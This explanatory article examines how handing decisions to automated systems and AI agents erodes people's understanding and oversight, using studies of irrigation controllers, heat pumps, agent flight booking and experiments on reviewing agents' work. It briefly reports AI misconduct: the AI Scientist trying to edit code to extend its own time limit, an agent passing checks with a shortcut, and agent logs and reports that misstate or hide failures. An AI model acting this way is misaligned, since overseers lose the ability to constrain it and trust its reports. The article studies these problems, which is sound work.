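# How delegating decisions to AI reduces human understanding of their consequences

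## What people delegate to machines and what they stop seeing

Software now makes many choices that people used to make, such as how long to water a lawn, when to run a heat pump or which flight to buy. A *delegated decision* is a choice that a person or institution hands to a machine, which then acts on it. Researchers in engineering, human-computer interaction, law and philosophy study how delegating affects people, including whether they come to understand less of what happens on their behalf. *Understanding* here means being able to say what a system did, why, what followed, and what would have happened otherwise.

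### Three delegated decisions

*Smart Irrigation Controllers in Residential Applications* (2023), a review of 80 studies, describes how garden sprinklers passed from human to machine control in stages. At first, the owner opened and closed a valve by hand. Timers arrived in the 1960s and ran the water on a schedule the owner had set. A weather-based controller, now the most common smart type, sets the schedule itself using data on rain, sunlight, temperature, wind and humidity. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2017) describes controllers that change their schedules daily or weekly and also allow for soil type and the sprinklers' flow rate. The machine now decides when to water and for how long. The owner sees the lawn, the water bill and perhaps a phone app, but not the estimate behind each run of how much water the soil and plants have lost to the air, or how the lawn would have looked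 with less water.

People who let a machine run their heating can also find it hard to see what their own settings do. Jensen, Kjeldskov and Skov (2018), in *Assisted Shifting of Electricity Use*, studied eight Danish households that lived with a system called HeatDial for 6 to 18 months. Each household set a preferred temperature, a lower limit and an upper limit. HeatDial then scheduled the heat pump, favouring the hours when electricity was cheapest on the spot market, and used a weather forecast and a thermal model of the house to keep within the limits. The app showed the current temperature, the expected cost of the next 24 hours and, after the first twelve months, a curve of expected temperatures. The households saved roughly 6 to 17 percent on the price of the electricity, but they could not easily see the effect of their settings because the rooms stayed about as warm as before.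 One initially enthusiastic man found it "difficult to understand what happens when you set these boundaries". A woman in another house, who said "It just runs", had stopped thinking about the system at all.

In November 2026 four companies, including Mastercard and the booking-technology firm Travelport, announced that an AI agent had found, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). This was a demonstration, not yet a public service. The traveller saw the flight and fare in a chat window and approved the booking and the amount, and the payment system would have stopped the purchase if the transaction had not matched that approval. This guards against buying the wrong ticket, but the traveller can't tell from one flight and its fare which other flights the agent passed over, or why. Travel companies are split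 on whether to allow such purchases. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that Booking.com's agent can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, while *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for its customers.

### From delegating an action to delegating discretion

An *advisory system* recommends an action that a person must carry out or approve. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) gives the example of diagnostic software that makes suggestions to a doctor, who makes the final decision. In *closed-loop control*, the system measures, decides and acts repeatedly, with no person between the steps. A prototype in *Development of a Smart Autonomous Irrigation System Using Iot and AI* (2025) can run with or without a person between the steps. In AI mode, its software compares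 predicted soil moisture with a threshold and decides how long to water each pot. In manual mode, it waters only when a person uses the app.

HeatDial is a *semi-autonomous system*, which means it acts within limits people set without needing approval for each action, and people can in principle stop it. An *AI agent* is an AI model connected to tools, so it can act as well as produce text. The two categories overlap, and the same agent can move between levels of authority, as the ticket-buying agent did when it searched freely but needed approval before it paid. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe similar levels of delegated authority, from recommendation, to reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes something in the world.

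They also argue that the thing to study is never the model alone. They write the whole system as

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H is the software around it (its tools, memory, permissions and approval steps), E is the environment it acts on, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. Changing H can change what the agent does even if M stays the same. People whom the agent affects may fall outside U altogether: they delegated nothing and yet bear some of the consequences.

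A person can delegate both the authority to act and *discretion*, the freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, uses this distinction to explain why agents are harder to supervise than earlier machines. Someone who sets a sprinkler timer for twenty minutes at six o'clock delegates an action. A weather-based controller has a little discretion because it chooses how long to water, but it follows a formula and serves a fixed purpose. Someone who asks an agent for "a cheap flight on Friday" delegates much more discretion, because the agent has to decide whether the price should include a suitcase, whether a six-hour layover is acceptable, and where to look.

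An agent gets from the request to the purchase in several steps. The model interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan. An action layer carries out the plan with tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment service. The model revises the plan based on the results and errors, and the cycle repeats until the agent delivers an output, along with an *action trace*, the record of the steps it took. The model may misread the goal when planning, or make a sensible plan and then depart from it when acting. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a person asks for and what the agent does the *goal-plan-execution gap*.

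In 2024, the company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a system that automates research. Its developers had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. The edit would still have served the goal of getting a result, but it would have removed a condition that the developers cared about.

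### The action, the reason and the consequences

The *observation gap* is the difference between what a system does, including its effects, and what the people responsible can see. They may not see the action itself, the reason for it, or its consequences. People often treat all three as one problem of "transparency", and the usual remedy is a better log.

A log does help people see what an agent did. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's numbers fell within the permitted error, so they passed. When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. Checking the output alone would never have caught this, because that fly happened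 to move at close to the average speed.

Reading a log takes work, however. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which researchers asked to name the two US cities farthest apart, west to east, among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, which is about half an hour's reading for a trivia question. Even a user who reads every word may be unable to say why the system picked a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, conclude that such questions can be "effectively unanswerable in practice". Asking the agent doesn't settle the matter, because its stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and its reports may conceal failures. (Passi is an author of both works, so they are not independent witnesses.)

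Some logs do let people explain a machine's decisions. Jensen and colleagues reconstructed one April day in one of the HeatDial homes from records of price savings, temperature and power use. The heat pump ran at around five in the morning because savings peaked then and the house had cooled almost to its lower limit of 18 degrees. It stood idle from seven until ten, when there was less to save. Late in the evening it heated the house beyond the preferred temperature so that the warmth would last into the expensive morning hours. The researchers could explain these choices because they had the records and knew the scheduling rule. A language model has no comparable rule for a user to look up, so even a complete log of an agent's actions can leave its choices unexplained.

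Consequences are a separate difficulty because a log normally covers only the system itself. A sprinkler's log might record twelve minutes of watering on Tuesday, but not whether the grass needed that much or where the run-off went. Total water use is a *proxy measure*, an easily measured stand-in for what people care about, and it can mislead badly. *Mimir* (2026), which concerns language-model agents for irrigation, does not treat low water use alone as good control, because a controller that never watered anything would get the best score while the plants suffered. Tracing consequences requires measurements outside the system and some comparison with what would have happened otherwise, neither of which a more detailed log would provide.

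### Four conditions of effective oversight

*Human oversight* is the work of supervising a system so that people notice and correct its failures. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) relays a distinction between oversight, meaning the monitoring of others' activities, and control, meaning the capacity to start, constrain or end an action. Passi and Singh include control within oversight, and they set four conditions:

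- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the system can do, how it works and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret the system's steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control:** the user can direct the system, for example by limiting its tools or forbidding certain actions.
- **Timely intervention:** the user can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the system before errors compound.

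Intervention depends on the other three, because a stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell that anything is wrong. Yet Passi and Singh find that builders mostly supply intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. If such a system causes harm, the user may take the blame for a failure they had no real chance of preventing. This problem is close to what philosophers call the responsibility gap.

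HeatDial met the observation condition fairly well but the knowledge condition poorly. Households had the app and a website showing past temperatures and electricity use. Even so, most participants had trouble telling shifting electricity use from reducing it, and one thought that a wider temperature range made the pump use less power, when it mainly moved the same use to cheaper hours.

The households had partial control over the system. They could set room temperatures but had no direct way to ask for more hot water, so one father learned to turn up the preferred temperature a couple of hours before his four children's Sunday bath. A man in another house sometimes put a temperature sensor in the fridge to make the system heat the living room faster. Both had learned enough about the system to trick it. Households could also switch the system off, but these well-insulated houses took about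 24 hours on average to change by one degree, so someone who woke up cold would have needed to act a day earlier.

The organisers of a British trial deliberately did not tell households when or how their heating would be adjusted, in order to find out whether they would notice. Nesta's *The future of heat* describes how Nesta, an innovation charity, and the energy supplier OVO remotely adjusted the heat pumps of 58 households on weekdays from January to April 2025. They raised the target temperature by one degree in the hours before 4pm, then lowered it to one degree below normal until 7pm. In 60 percent of weekly survey responses, participants reported no difference in comfort. Some found out about the changes anyway by looking at the schedules in their app. OVO's *‘Set and forget’ eases grid strain and keeps consumers cosy, study shows* (2025) describes most participants as unaware that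 anyone was managing their heating. That isn't quite right, because they knew OVO was altering it and had agreed to this, although most couldn't feel the changes.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that delegation reduces understanding describes a change, so testing it requires a comparison. Researchers could ask the same questions of people who delegate a task and similar people who do it themselves: what happened, why, what followed, and what would have happened otherwise? The claim would gain support if the delegators did worse, and worse still as they handed over more discretion or as time went on. It would lose support if they did as well or better, or if neither group had understood much to begin with. For example, a gardener with a hand valve doesn't know how moist the soil is either, and the Danish heat pumps already ran semi-automatically before HeatDial was introduced.

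The Danish study contains evidence on both sides. There was confusion over settings, but half of the households kept using the app throughout, and several began keeping their own monthly or even daily logs. Most also started to think of comfort as a range of temperatures, an idea they had picked up from the system. The study can't settle the question because it had only eight households and no comparison group.

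Satisfaction with a device is weak evidence of its effects. In *Predicting Satisfaction with Smart Irrigation Controllers and Their Long‐Term Use*, Morera, Monaghan and colleagues (2017) compared survey answers with water-use records from homes in central Florida. Owners' satisfaction depended largely on how the garden looked and whether they believed the controller saved water. The measured change in their water use did not predict their satisfaction. Owners who knew more about how the device worked were also more likely to keep using it, so a survey of long-term users may find them well informed because those who understood it less have stopped using it.

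People can also get good results from a system without understanding what it is doing. In the British trial, the households' heating used about 30 percent less electricity between 4pm and 7pm than that of a comparison group, and 88 percent of survey responses expressed satisfaction with the temperature at home, although the organisers had kept the schedule from them. These were volunteers, however, and 91 percent had been satisfied before the trial began. Nor does understanding a machine guarantee good results. A sprinkler timer is easy to understand, yet according to the 2023 irrigation review, timer-controlled systems in the United States apply 47 percent more water on average than manual watering, largely because owners set them for the height of summer and rarely adjust them. Smart controllers are harder to understand, but are estimated in the review to save up to 15 percent among typical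 users and 40 percent or more among heavy waterers. Some of these controllers raised water use in gardens that had been getting too little, which was what they were meant to do. An owner who didn't know how the controller worked would have had trouble telling whether the higher bill was caused by a fault.

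## Theories of why delegation reduces understanding

Researchers have described five ways delegating a decision could reduce people's understanding of it. People lose practice at the task and the feedback they used to get from their own actions. The system that replaces them may be opaque, act too often or too fast for anyone to review, or interact with other systems without anyone overseeing the whole. Several of these ideas are decades older than AI agents and come from the study of factories, power stations and aircraft.

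### Loss of practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of lost practice. It describes process plants where automatic controls run normal production and a human operator stands ready to take over. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automatic controls may be a novice again. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

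Bainbridge also argued that knowledge fades, because people easily recall only what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) raises the same concern about office work, where firms now give AI the routine tasks through which junior staff used to become experts.

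Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, turns this into a formula for the share of work that people must keep doing themselves to hold their skill steady:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ reflects how fast people gain skill by dealing with failures, and γ reflects how fast they lose it otherwise. As π falls, h rises towards 1. Bauer's illustrative figures give an h of 75 percent for software development, where he assumes the AI fails 30 percent of the time, and 92 percent for radiology, where he assumes 10 percent. The formula assumes that people learn only from failures, but a radiologist presumably learns from ordinary scans as well. The percentages are therefore probably too high, even if Bauer is right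 that h rises as the AI fails less often.

### Loss of feedback

Even a well-practised operator can miss a fault that the machine is correcting. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the plane then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, points out that the crew could in theory have seen the problem coming, because the autopilot turned the same control wheels that the pilots used, but nothing drew their attention to the wheels. He concludes that poor feedback was to blame, and that a better-designed autopilot would have reported how much it was correcting.

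The better a controller works, the less people can learn by watching the result. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) gives the example of a house whose owner adjusts the heating and cooling every morning to keep the indoor temperature at y₀. If X is the outdoor temperature, C the amount of cooling and Y the indoor temperature, then

C = X − y₀ + ε₁

Y = X − C + ε₂ = y₀ − ε₁ + ε₂

where ε₁ is the owner's error in setting the controls and ε₂ is random fluctuation. The outdoor temperature has dropped out of the second equation. Anyone who compared indoor and outdoor temperatures would find no relationship, although the weather is acting on the house all the time. Economists have made the same point about monetary policy. As Peston (1972) recounts, a perfectly successful policy would show no correlation between changes in money and the level of economic activity.

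The HeatDial households had this problem because their rooms stayed about as warm whatever the heat pump was doing. As long as the control is slightly imperfect, someone with records of the weather, the controller's actions and the indoor temperature can still work out how the weather and the controller's actions each affect the house.

Sometimes people get no feedback on whether a machine's recommendation was right. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a person who supervises a machine that makes recommendations, such as whether a doctor should perform a biopsy. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only if the biopsy goes ahead. Under some conditions, the supervisor in this model never determines whether the machine's judgment is better than their own, however many cases they see, and may also come to believe wrongly that it is.

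Some older experimental evidence supports the idea that taking part in a task helps people notice faults. Strauch's 2017 retrospective, also called *Ironies of Automation*, describes a study by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one.

### Opacity of learned systems

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, users' lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and character of machine learning. Disclosure would help with secrecy, and education with lack of knowledge, but neither would make a very large learned model easy to follow. Wood and Rebera's *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that developers may replace a model within weeks or months,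 before anyone has finished examining it.

Even developers have this difficulty. The AI company Anthropic writes of large language models on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers know some things, and the same site lists work on the geometric structure that a model uses in a counting task. But explaining one such ability is far from explaining why an agent chose a particular supplier or deleted a particular file.

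Opacity does more harm when the system can act on its own output. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff using software that picks out possible threats on video. It flags an unarmed man, someone looks at the footage, and nothing happens to him. If the same software controlled a weapon, it could kill him before anyone looked. Wood and Rebera still think people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good practical judgement and know enough about what the system does. This may be true of today's officers and doctors, who built up their judgement by doing the work, but it's less likely to be true of their successors if Bainbridge is right that they won't get the same experience.

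### Volume, speed and interaction

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares the rate G at which a system produces decisions that need approval with the rate H at which a person can properly verify them. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can examine each decision. As G rises further above H, the reviewer has less time for each one and eventually approves decisions based on indirect signs. A programmer, for example, might approve an agent's code because it passed its automated tests.

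Reviewers can also be too slow to check even a single decision. Bainbridge noted that a computer may decide faster, and weigh more factors, than the operator who is supposed to check it, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Yet the plant's owners may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. In that case, she wrote, the human monitor has been given "an impossible task".

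Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) assumes that the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year and review capacity by a fixed amount, so the load eventually exceeds capacity. If the load grows by 30 percent a year and capacity would otherwise stay constant, doubling the number of reviewers postpones that point by only 2.6 years. Naito limits the argument to institutions where outsiders can submit as much as they like, such as patent offices and courts. A hospital with a fairly stable caseload might keep up. He hasn't calibrated the model on real institutions, but he cites evidence that patent examiners who get fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

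Several systems acting together can produce effects that don't appear in any one system's records. According to Strauch, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant by how the plant's parts interacted. The plant was so complex that its operators didn't know how some parts could affect each other, and the parts depended on each other so closely that a small fault could have large consequences. As systems are added, the number of pairs that could affect each other grows much faster than the number of systems. Five systems form 10 pairs, and fifty form 1,225.

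If thousands of heat pumps respond to the same electricity price, they might all run at five in the morning and create a new peak in demand. Each pump's log might show a sensible decision, but someone would have to look at the whole grid to see the peak. AI agents also add to the volume of activity that people have to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this activity as compounding with the number of agents, and warns that it can overwhelm reviewers long before any visible failure.

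### A model of missed errors

A short formula shows how a more accurate system can leave people with more undetected errors:

missed errors = N·e·(1 − r·d)

N is the number of decisions, e the share that are wrong, r the share that someone reviews, and d the chance that a reviewer notices an error in a decision they review. The table compares a small operation with a much larger one that uses a better system. The figures are invented. Experiments on people supervising agents give a better idea of realistic values of d.

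| Per day | Small operation | Large operation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decisions (N) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share reviewed (r) | 100% | 2% |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 40% |
| Errors made | 5 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 4 | 0.4 |
| Errors missed | 1 | 49.6 |

The error rate fell to a tenth of its earlier level, but the number of missed errors rose about fiftyfold. Reviewers now check 200 decisions a day, twice as many as before, but find an error only once every two or three days, when they used to find four a day. To them, the system appears to have improved enormously. Naito makes the same point with a similar model, in which institutions respond to the errors they observe while undetected errors rise with the volume of decisions.

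Better detection wouldn't help much while reviewers look at so few decisions. Raising d back to 80 percent would still leave 49.2 missed errors. If reviewers checked all 10,000 decisions with d at 80 percent, they would miss 10. At the large operation's level of review, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent to bring missed errors back to one a day.

The table also shows, however, that the chance of any one decision containing an undetected error has halved, from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. If people would otherwise have made the same 10,000 decisions with more mistakes, delegation has reduced the harm. Naito replies that high-risk fields should be judged by the total number of serious failures, which will grow if the number of decisions grows faster than the error rate falls. That is a good answer when automation creates decisions that nobody would otherwise have made,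 but a weaker one when the number of patients or loan applicants stays the same.

In the model, errors are independent, so the number missed each day stays close to 50. The same average could come from a fault that spoils all 10,000 decisions on one day in 200 and none on the rest. Reviewers would almost certainly notice such a fault, but perhaps only after thousands of decisions had taken effect. Shared errors also make it risky to use one AI to check another. A second system that independently caught 90 percent of the missed errors would reduce them from 50 a day to 5. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may have the same blind spots, in which case the second would catch far fewer and give false confidence.

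The model also treats the error rate, e, as known, but real reviewers know only how many errors they found. In the large operation, they find 0.4 a day among 200 decisions. If they think they catch 80 percent of errors but catch only 40 percent, they will estimate the error rate at 0.25 percent, half its true value. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would measure d directly.

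### When checking pays

Reviewing a decision costs time, so people have a reason to stop. If an error causes a loss L and a check costs c, checking one more decision pays only if

e·d·L > c

With L = $100 and c = $1, a check in the small operation is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4, which is more than it costs, but a check in the large operation is worth only 0.005 × 0.4 × $100 = $0.20. An error in the large operation would have to cost more than $500 for a check to be worth more than $1. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls shallow review "the rational response even for someone who intends to be careful" when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It also describes a study in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the cost of an error was more obvious, as the rule would predict.

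The same reasoning can lead people to defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models people as weighing the gain from deciding for themselves against the effort it takes. Suppose a person would be right 90 percent of the time and the AI 88 percent, and a correct answer is worth $10. Working out the answer adds only 20 cents of expected value, so someone who values the effort at 50 cents will accept the AI's answer. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models human effort as falling when the AI improves and reaching zero once the AI is good enough. While the AI is still unreliable, the lost effort can outweigh what the AI contributes, so the two together do worse than before.

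The amount of checking that makes sense for the reviewer may be too little for everyone else. If an error costs the firm $100 and other people $900, a check in the large operation is worth $2 overall but only 20 cents to the firm. Catalini and colleagues expect this to push companies towards using unverified agents, because the companies keep the gains and pass on much of the risk.

The rule leaves out what people learn when they check and find nothing wrong. Each such check gives the reviewer some practice and some idea of how the system normally behaves. If people stop checking, d may fall further, and checking will then be even less worthwhile.

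The rule also assumes that reviewers pick decisions at random. If they could identify a risky 2 percent of decisions that contained half the errors, each check would be worth $5, and they would catch 10 errors a day and miss 40. Checking would then be worthwhile again, provided someone still understood the system well enough to identify those decisions.

### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

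Mitchell and colleagues combine several of these mechanisms into an argument that using AI agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. The argument starts from a well-supported claim that people need to supervise agents while they run, because developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance and a finished output can hide a mistake, as it did in the fruit-fly analysis.

Supervision takes attention and a willingness to doubt the machine. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Researchers have also found in many settings that people accept wrong suggestions from automated systems. These limits are well established, although much of the evidence comes from studies of machines quite unlike today's agents.

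The more distinctive claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence or solve problems themselves, and so become worse at spotting the agents' mistakes. The evidence for this is less direct. They cite early findings on people who wrote essays with a chatbot and a study of skill loss among doctors using AI in colonoscopy, though Bauer notes that critics have contested the study's causal interpretation. For agents themselves, they draw largely on users' own accounts and on research into how programmers review agents' work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that nearly all its evidence on oversight predates agents that carry out long tasks. The claim that skill loss extends to people who oversee agents is therefore a reasonable inference from similar cases rather than a measured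 effect.

The slogan also conflates temporary fatigue with lasting skill loss. A reviewer who has approved a hundred requests in a row may be tired but will probably recover after a break, while a programmer who hasn't written code for a year may need months of practice. Most of the evidence on lasting skill loss concerns people who let a machine do their task, not people who supervise it closely. Someone who works through part of an agent's analysis independently may keep or even improve their skills.

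The final step is training, where companies may treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and support it with evidence that people prefer AI models that flatter them. They also note that developers increasingly use AI ratings in place of human ones, which they take as a further reason not to rely on human feedback to correct the system. But this shift would also weaken the loop, since tired people's approvals would count for less.

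Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and follow as they happen. They agree that better displays would help but doubt that displays would be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) supports that doubt with evidence that a redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

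### Did people ever understand such systems?

Markets, bureaucracies and power grids worked before AI even though no one fully understood them. A shopper can't explain the price of copper, and an applicant for a building permit rarely knows how each official handles the application. Delegating decisions to AI can't have reduced this understanding if people never had it.

Before decisions were delegated to AI, many people each understood a part of the system, and others could ask them about it. Bainbridge begins her paper with a quotation about how electric power networks, though highly automated, still need people to supervise, adjust and improve them. Norman illustrates what such people contribute with a thought experiment in which a captain hands control of a plane to either an autopilot or the first officer. For the captain, control is automatic in both cases. But if an engine is slowly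 failing, the first officer will probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain will start to investigate, whereas the autopilots of the time would keep correcting without telling the captain.

People don't always speak up or notice, though. Norman also describes a commuter plane that crashed in Massachusetts in 1979. The first officer warned that the approach was too low, and the captain didn't answer. The captain, who was also president of the airline, rarely answered anyone, so the first officer didn't realise that the captain was incapacitated and possibly dead. In a United Airlines simulator study in which captains subtly pretended to be incapacitated, a quarter of the simulated planes hit the ground.

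The objection is therefore right in some cases. An organisation may lose no understanding when it replaces a clerk who processes forms without reading them. But it does lose understanding if the clerk would have asked why forty applications had the same address, unless the new system reports such oddities to someone who can look into them.

### Does delegation free attention for larger questions?

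People have limited attention, so a pilot who doesn't have to hold the plane level can think about the weather or the route. Norman accepts that automation reduced crews' workload and that accident rates fell as it spread. If delegation lets people think about more important things, they might understand less about each small action but more about the task as a whole.

Experiments that Bainbridge reviews give this idea partial support. In one, people performed a single simple task better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in more depth during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because it left them free to think. But they reported planning in less depth in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was already dealing with those conditions. Delegation seems most likely to help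 when people are overloaded and have another problem that clearly needs their attention.

People often need knowledge of the small decisions to think well about the large ones. Bainbridge argued that operators develop new strategies from what they have learned by running the process. The same may be true in an office. A manager who lets an agent settle every customer complaint has more time to reconsider the refund policy, but no longer reads the complaints that would show what is wrong with it. The agent could summarise them, but the manager would then depend on its choice of what to include. Reading a random sample of the originals each week would take some of the freed time, but would let the manager check the summary against them.

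## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

Psychologists were testing how well people supervise machines decades before AI agents existed. In a 1995 experiment, researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise) and then had the system fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do next. The researchers thought they understood less probably because they had been receiving information passively instead of working through it. They call this the *out-of-the-loop problem* and found that it depended on how much control people had kept.

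*Automation complacency* is a related problem, in which people stop monitoring a machine closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the machine for their attention. Many people use AI agents this way, since they start the agent on a task and do something else while it works.

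An operator can easily tell when a navigation aid stops working, but an AI agent's mistake may be hidden in a finished result, as it was in the fruit-fly analysis.

### Silent and visible failures

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began *Looks Fine to Me* by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they checked an AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Some knowingly skipped checks when little was at stake, while others realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

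The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the fault. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

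In one task, the code had to add up members' charges, but a silent defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the billing task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it.

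Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how carefully people think they have checked, what they visibly do, and whether they find and fix the error. Most participants who missed a defect had done more than accept the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond running the required checks. In 23 cases, though, the extra work was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined something related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more by other means.

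People can therefore feel vigilant and stay busy without understanding what they are approving. One participant who had accepted the code and run the tests said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation". Asking the agent to write the tests doesn't solve this unless the person knows what the tests leave out.

Participants had some sense of when they had checked properly. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough for the one they fixed, by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they missed it), although some of that time presumably went on the repair. They spent 62 percent of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43 percent where they missed it. A supervisor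 who isn't typing may be reading the code, so counting keystrokes would be a poor way for an employer to judge who is supervising well.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17 percent, while the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that practice at supervising agents doesn't make up for not knowing how to do the work, which fits Bainbridge's worry about lost practice.

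The experiment gives no comparable success rate for visible failures, because participants were told what was wrong and couldn't continue until the checks passed. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A visible failure seems to make people look harder, but one success may be enough to reassure them. But only six people were in the group with a task in between, and across the whole experiment participants fixed silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure.

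Finding out about hidden errors may have helped more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better, but didn't check more often. Practice with the tasks could explain some of the improvement. Still, the result gives some support to the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues to plant known errors in an agent's output, provided that reviewers learn afterwards which ones they missed.

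### Do people understand more when they see more steps?

One possible remedy is to show people more of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three Microsoft Research studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps as text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. The participant and agent together got this wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The most common error, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which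 said it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting the agent's work. Participants identified 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the questions were. But participants' explanations suggest that, with the flowchart, they often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable.

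For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record of steps. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, and links led to the supporting text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

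g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

M₁ is the average with the new display, M₀ is the average with the old one, s is the standard deviation (how widely results spread around the average), and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

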